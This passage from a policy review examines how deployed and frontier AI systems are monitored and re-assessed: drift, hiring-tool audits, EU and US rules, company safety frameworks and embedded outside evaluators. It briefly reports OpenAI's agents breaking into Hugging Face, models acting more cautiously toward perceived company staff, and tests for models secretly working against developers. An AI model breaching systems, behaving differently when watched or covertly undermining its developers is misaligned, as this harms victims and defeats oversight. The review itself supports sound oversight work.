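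The experts consulted by Rao and colleagues also said that people may not keep up as a company rapidly brings in more users, and that it is hard to find staff who can oversee monitoring. Language models can judge the answers instead, but then somebody has to check their judgments. Monitoring also costs more when agents carry out long tasks, and some companies may decide not to monitor at all.

Rao and colleagues describe methods for monitoring deployed AI as "nascent". They found no trusted standards for choosing methods and tools, and few agreed starting points or thresholds. Workshop participants were still asking what should trigger a new evaluation, how monitoring differs from an audit, and whether "continuous" monitoring literally means monitoring without a break.

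These findings come from expert opinion and published papers, so they don't measure how often monitoring fails. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, and the review includes papers only up to that June. Several of the cheap tests for detecting a changed model came later, so change detection is probably more mature than the review suggests.

Judging whether a change did harm is still difficult, because monitors often lack correct answers to compare the system's outputs with. Rao and colleagues note that these answers can be late, expensive or unavailable. For example, an employer can eventually see how well its hires perform, but it never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done.

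## What do laws and company policies require?

Most AI rules require a check about once a year or after an important change, and the company usually decides which changes are important. Many also let the company do the checking itself, but New York City's hiring law and the EU's rules for very large online platforms require an outside audit every year. Under US medical-device rules, a government authority can approve a range of future changes, and the tests for them, in advance.

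### The rules compared

| Rule | What is checked | By whom | How often | Which change forces a new check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Bias by sex, race and ethnicity in tools for hiring and promotion | An independent auditor | No more than a year before use | None named |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements | The provider; for some systems, an outside body | Monitoring throughout use (Article 72), with no set interval | A "substantial modification" |
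| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Large-scale risks from the most capable models | The provider, often with outside evaluators | An updated report every six months for a provider's top models, with exceptions | Reason to believe that the safety case no longer holds |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risks and compliance at very large platforms and search engines | The platform, then an independent auditor | Yearly | A new feature likely to have a critical effect on risks |
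| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models | The developer | Yearly review of its safety framework; summaries on internal use every three months | Release of a new or substantially modified model |
| US medical devices with a change plan | Safety and effectiveness after each change | The manufacturer, using tests the authority has approved | At each change | Any significant change outside the plan |
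| US banking guidance of April 2026 | Banks' models, but not generative AI | The bank | According to risk | Left largely to the bank's judgement |

Under the New York City law, the auditor compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of one group and 50% of the group selected most often, the first group's "impact ratio" is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no test for career gaps, so a hiring tool could mark down applicants with gaps for years while the employer using it met every requirement. The law also doesn't define when an updated tool stops counting as the one the auditor tested.

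The EU AI Act will impose more requirements on the same tool, but not yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. If a tool used in the private sector is already on the market by the relevant date, these duties will apply only if its design later changes significantly.

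Article 72 of the Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, but lets them decide how often to do this and what to measure. The Act also requires employers to keep the system's logs for at least six months. An auditor who comes once a year may therefore find that the employer has deleted half of the year's logs.

The two state laws apply to the developers of the largest models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's three-month schedule is a default, and a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state in writing. Both laws also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to Kwon and Casper, these are 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Because the deadlines cover only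 incidents a company knows about, they do not limit how long a fault can go unnoticed.

In banking, guidance from 2011 called for banks to review each model at least once a year. The April 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI, whose behaviour is the hardest to predict from an earlier test. State authorities, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have partly filled the gap. In September their umbrella group published an optional set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

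### Approving medical changes in advance

A manufacturer of medical software normally needs a new approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That discourages improvements to software that could learn from each month's patients. Since a law of 2022, the manufacturer has been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The FDA's guidance asks for three documents:

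1. A description of each planned change, specific enough for the FDA to assess.
2. A protocol for making the change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive the update.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and compares the changed device with the original. It also has to consider what happens if the manufacturer makes all the changes.

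If the FDA approves a manufacturer's plan for changing a device, the manufacturer can make any change the plan describes without a new application, but only if the change passes the plan's tests. Changing the device's intended use requires a new application, and changing the plan itself usually does too.

The approach suits AI because it replaces the question of whether a change is "significant" with a list drawn up in advance. The comparison with the original device also guards against many small changes that each look harmless. But the plan covers only changes that the manufacturer makes, and a fault may have another cause.

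*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in breast-cancer screening. A software update to the X-ray equipment changed how the images looked, and an unchanged AI model began recalling three times as many women for further tests. The remedy was to recalibrate the model's decision threshold for the new software version.

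Suppose a manufacturer's plan allowed this recalibration. Comparing about 180 scans from before the update with 180 from after it would usually be enough to detect a rise in the recall rate from 4% to 12%. Showing that the new threshold still finds cancers is much harder. To detect a fall in the share of cancers found from 90% to 85%, the manufacturer would need about 680 confirmed cancers in each sample, which means about 114,000 scans per sample if six women in a thousand have cancer. The manufacturer would have to find this data when it made the update, even if the FDA had approved the test years earlier.

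Rotalinti and colleagues report the consensus of an expert group that the UK's medical-device authority convened. The group separates drift by what has changed:

| Type of drift | What changes | Medical example | Equivalent for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | The inputs | New scanner software | More nurses apply |
| Target drift | How common the outcome is, or how people record it | A pandemic raises the rate of pneumonia | More of the applicants are qualified |
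| Concept drift | The relationship between inputs and outcome | New criteria for diagnosing a disease | The employer redefines "qualified" |

A fall in accuracy alone doesn't show which type of drift has occurred, and different types need different repairs. A higher threshold might deal with the new scanner, but new diagnostic criteria may require relabelling the data and retraining the model. The group therefore recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients. This recommendation is expert opinion, and the review doesn't measure whether change plans have made devices safer.

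### What counts as a substantial modification?

The EU AI Act also exempts planned changes, but it relies more on the provider's judgement. A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into use, and again after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change after that point which meets both of these conditions:

- The provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment.
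- It affects whether the system complies with the Act's requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems include accuracy, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Under Article 43, a system must undergo a new conformity assessment if it is substantially modified. For systems that keep learning in use, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

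The table applies the definition to the hiring tool. No court has tested these readings.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model in a way that its original assessment planned for | Not substantial |
| The supplier replaces the model without a plan, and accuracy falls below the required level | Substantial |
| The employer starts using the tool to decide whom to dismiss | Substantial, because the purpose has changed; the employer takes on the provider's duties |
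| Applicants start writing with AI | Not a modification, because the system itself hasn't changed; only monitoring can pick it up |

A supplier often can't know whether an unplanned change affects compliance until it has tested the new version, so one that does little testing may honestly believe it has made no substantial modification. The Act's definition also doesn't say whether to judge a series of small changes together, so a supplier could treat each one as immaterial. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on the definition, which could settle the question of small changes by telling suppliers to compare each new version with the last one assessed.

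For hiring tools, the new assessment isn't an audit in the sense used here, because the provider carries it out internally. Nobody outside the company has to approve the plan for future changes either. A medical manufacturer has to persuade the FDA that its list of changes and its pass marks are reasonable, whereas a hiring tool's provider only has to document its own. A vague plan that foresaw "periodic model updates" might seem to exempt almost every change from a new assessment, though an authority could challenge that later.

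### Systems that change inside a company

Company-defined triggers are weakest for systems that a developer uses only internally. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper analysed the two state laws, the EU rules and a proposed US federal law, and found that none deals fully with an internal system that keeps changing.

For example, a developer might assess a system in January, then spend February fine-tuning it every day, connecting new tools and building it into more of the company's work. By March the system may be able to do far more. But both state laws let the company set its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require disclosure. If no single day's change meets those criteria, the company doesn't have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary, which doesn't have to include the test results behind it. Staff can also copy the assessed system and develop each copy for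 a different job, which may make it unclear which system the January assessment describes.

The EU code ties new assessments to changes such as additional tools or more computing power per answer, which should work better than tying them to a fixed date. But a provider must update its report only when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the change has materially undermined its safety case. The detailed reports are also due only when a provider puts a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the European authorities mostly receive a general description of the company's procedures.

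The proposed federal law would let officials request a developer's code and model weights, but they would first have to find out which developers had relevant systems. New York partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to register every two years, although the register lists only the companies, not their internal systems.

Kwon and Casper read these laws but didn't measure how companies comply with them. A quarterly summary also at least limits how long a company can go without reporting a change. Even so, events later in 2026 support their concern. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October. A yearly check could have missed all three, and a quarterly one might have covered two at once.

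Evaluators can work around the missing release dates by assessing the whole company at a set time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which the nonprofit evaluator tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to the most capable internal models it had during a four-week window, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR intends to repeat such assessments periodically, whether or not a company decides it has something new to release.

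### What the companies promise

The largest developers also have their own safety frameworks, and SB 53 holds a large developer to the one it publishes.

| Framework | Regular interval | What starts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3, February 2026) | A risk report every three to six months | Release of a model significantly more capable than those in the last report |
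| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | None | A new frontier model; an agent, even an internal one, that is a substantial advance; a change such as customer fine-tuning that makes the old assessment inapplicable |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | "Regularly" for models; yearly for the framework | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

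Earlier versions of these policies set numerical thresholds for retesting. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for new tests whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) doubled. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning, and Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning. An auditor with the right data could have checked whether a company had passed such a threshold, but it is much harder to show that a company was wrong to call an advance insubstantial.

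Numerical thresholds still require judgement, however, as one of Anthropic's shows. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) explains that the company has promised extra protection against theft, and monitoring of all its AI development, by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration had not yet reached a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

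METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its best estimate for October was a factor of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold looks already crossed.

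That range is too wide to tell on which day the factor passed 2. If the protections have to be ready by then, it would be safer to act when a factor of 2 first becomes plausible than to wait until it is the best estimate.

METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it describes. Its review of the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not appear until May (METR, 2026). By November, two more internal models had finished training, and METR could take them into account only because its longer investigation was running at the same time.

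Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before release, to supplement its own framework. But developers can decline such tests. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

Critics also question how binding the frameworks are. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a claim by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that, alongside its main policy, Anthropic has written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use. If that is right, and the weaker document is what counts under state law, the promises about internal models would be voluntary.

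### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators stay longer at their offices. Both had promised independent assessment under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

| Evaluator and company | Stay | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture |
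| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | One run only in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Nothing published about internal-only models |
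| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement is the broadest. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like" and says that the company wants to narrow the gap between what it and evaluators know about its systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks these were justified. Other evaluators start with less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

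Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's other staff can't see the team's work, and that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for competitors.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI can also request redactions, but the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organisations plan a longer assessment in early 2027.

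According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

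The quality of OpenAI's test design probably doesn't change from week to week, so a six-week review of it could stay useful for months. But reviewers with six weeks of access can't tell whether staff will follow the company's safety rules in March. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessments covers that question, while METR's remit at Anthropic includes the company's practices.

Time on site also limits how thorough an evaluator can be. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and another researcher investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

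Redactions can leave readers with conclusions they can't check, even when the company doesn't change the conclusions themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster. He added that this assessment was separate from the new programme of resident evaluators.

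Publication may also come late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the public hears of them. This delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but it means that employers choosing a supplier wait longer for any warning of a fault.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom banking authorities station inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is legal power, since a bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may see, while Anthropic and OpenAI do both. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what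 evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its talks, and OpenAI says it doesn't seek to approve whole reports.

Working among a company's staff can also make an evaluator less critical. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls this a recipe for "cultural capture". The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, shares that worry but says auditors need access to people more than to documents. An evaluator might reduce the danger by rotating its staff, but it would then lose people who have learned how the company works.

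The models may also react to residents. In August, Transluce found that models adapt to the person they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. An evaluator using an employee's account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers do.

### How much changes in a year?

A yearly cycle looks slow beside the progress of the most capable models. METR measures this progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. Over *T* months it therefore grows by a factor of

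2^(*T*/3.6)

which is about 10 in a year.

Suppose a developer wants new safeguards in place before any of its models can complete 100-hour tasks. If it checks only at fixed intervals, it has to add them when models reach a lower level, because a model could pass 100 hours before the next check. The table shows how much lower, assuming that the trend continues and that safeguards take no time to install.

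| Time between checks | Example of a rule with this interval | Growth between checks | Level at which the developer must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | California's summaries on internal use | 1.8 times | 56 hours |
| 6 months | Reports on top models under the EU code | 3.2 times | 31 hours |
| 12 months | Yearly review of a safety framework | 10 times | 10 hours |
| 24 months | New York's registration of developers | 100 times | 1 hour |

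The best public models in METR's tests can already complete tasks of up to 27 hours. This developer should have acted some time ago if it checks yearly, but would still have a little time if it checks every six months. If the safeguards take three months to build, the levels in the table fall by almost half.

METR's estimate describes successive models, not a single model in use. A hiring tool that keeps the same model doesn't become ten times as capable by next year, so the estimate is no reason to repeat the tool's bias audit every few weeks. It becomes relevant if the supplier moves the hiring tool to each new model, or gives the model tools that let it do more without a recruiter. The tasks are also mostly about software, and the length of task a model can complete doesn't show whether it treats applicants fairly.

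Faster progress affects what developers need to test as well as when. Tasks that take people up to 27 hours can distinguish today's models, but if the trend holds, next year's models will complete nearly all of them, and repeating the same tasks will no longer show how much has changed. To establish how long tasks take, skilled people have to do them. For 100 tasks of 27 hours each, this requires 2,700 hours of work, or more than a year for one person. For 100 tasks ten times as long, it would take more than 13 people a year, by which time the length of the tasks models can complete would have grown tenfold again.
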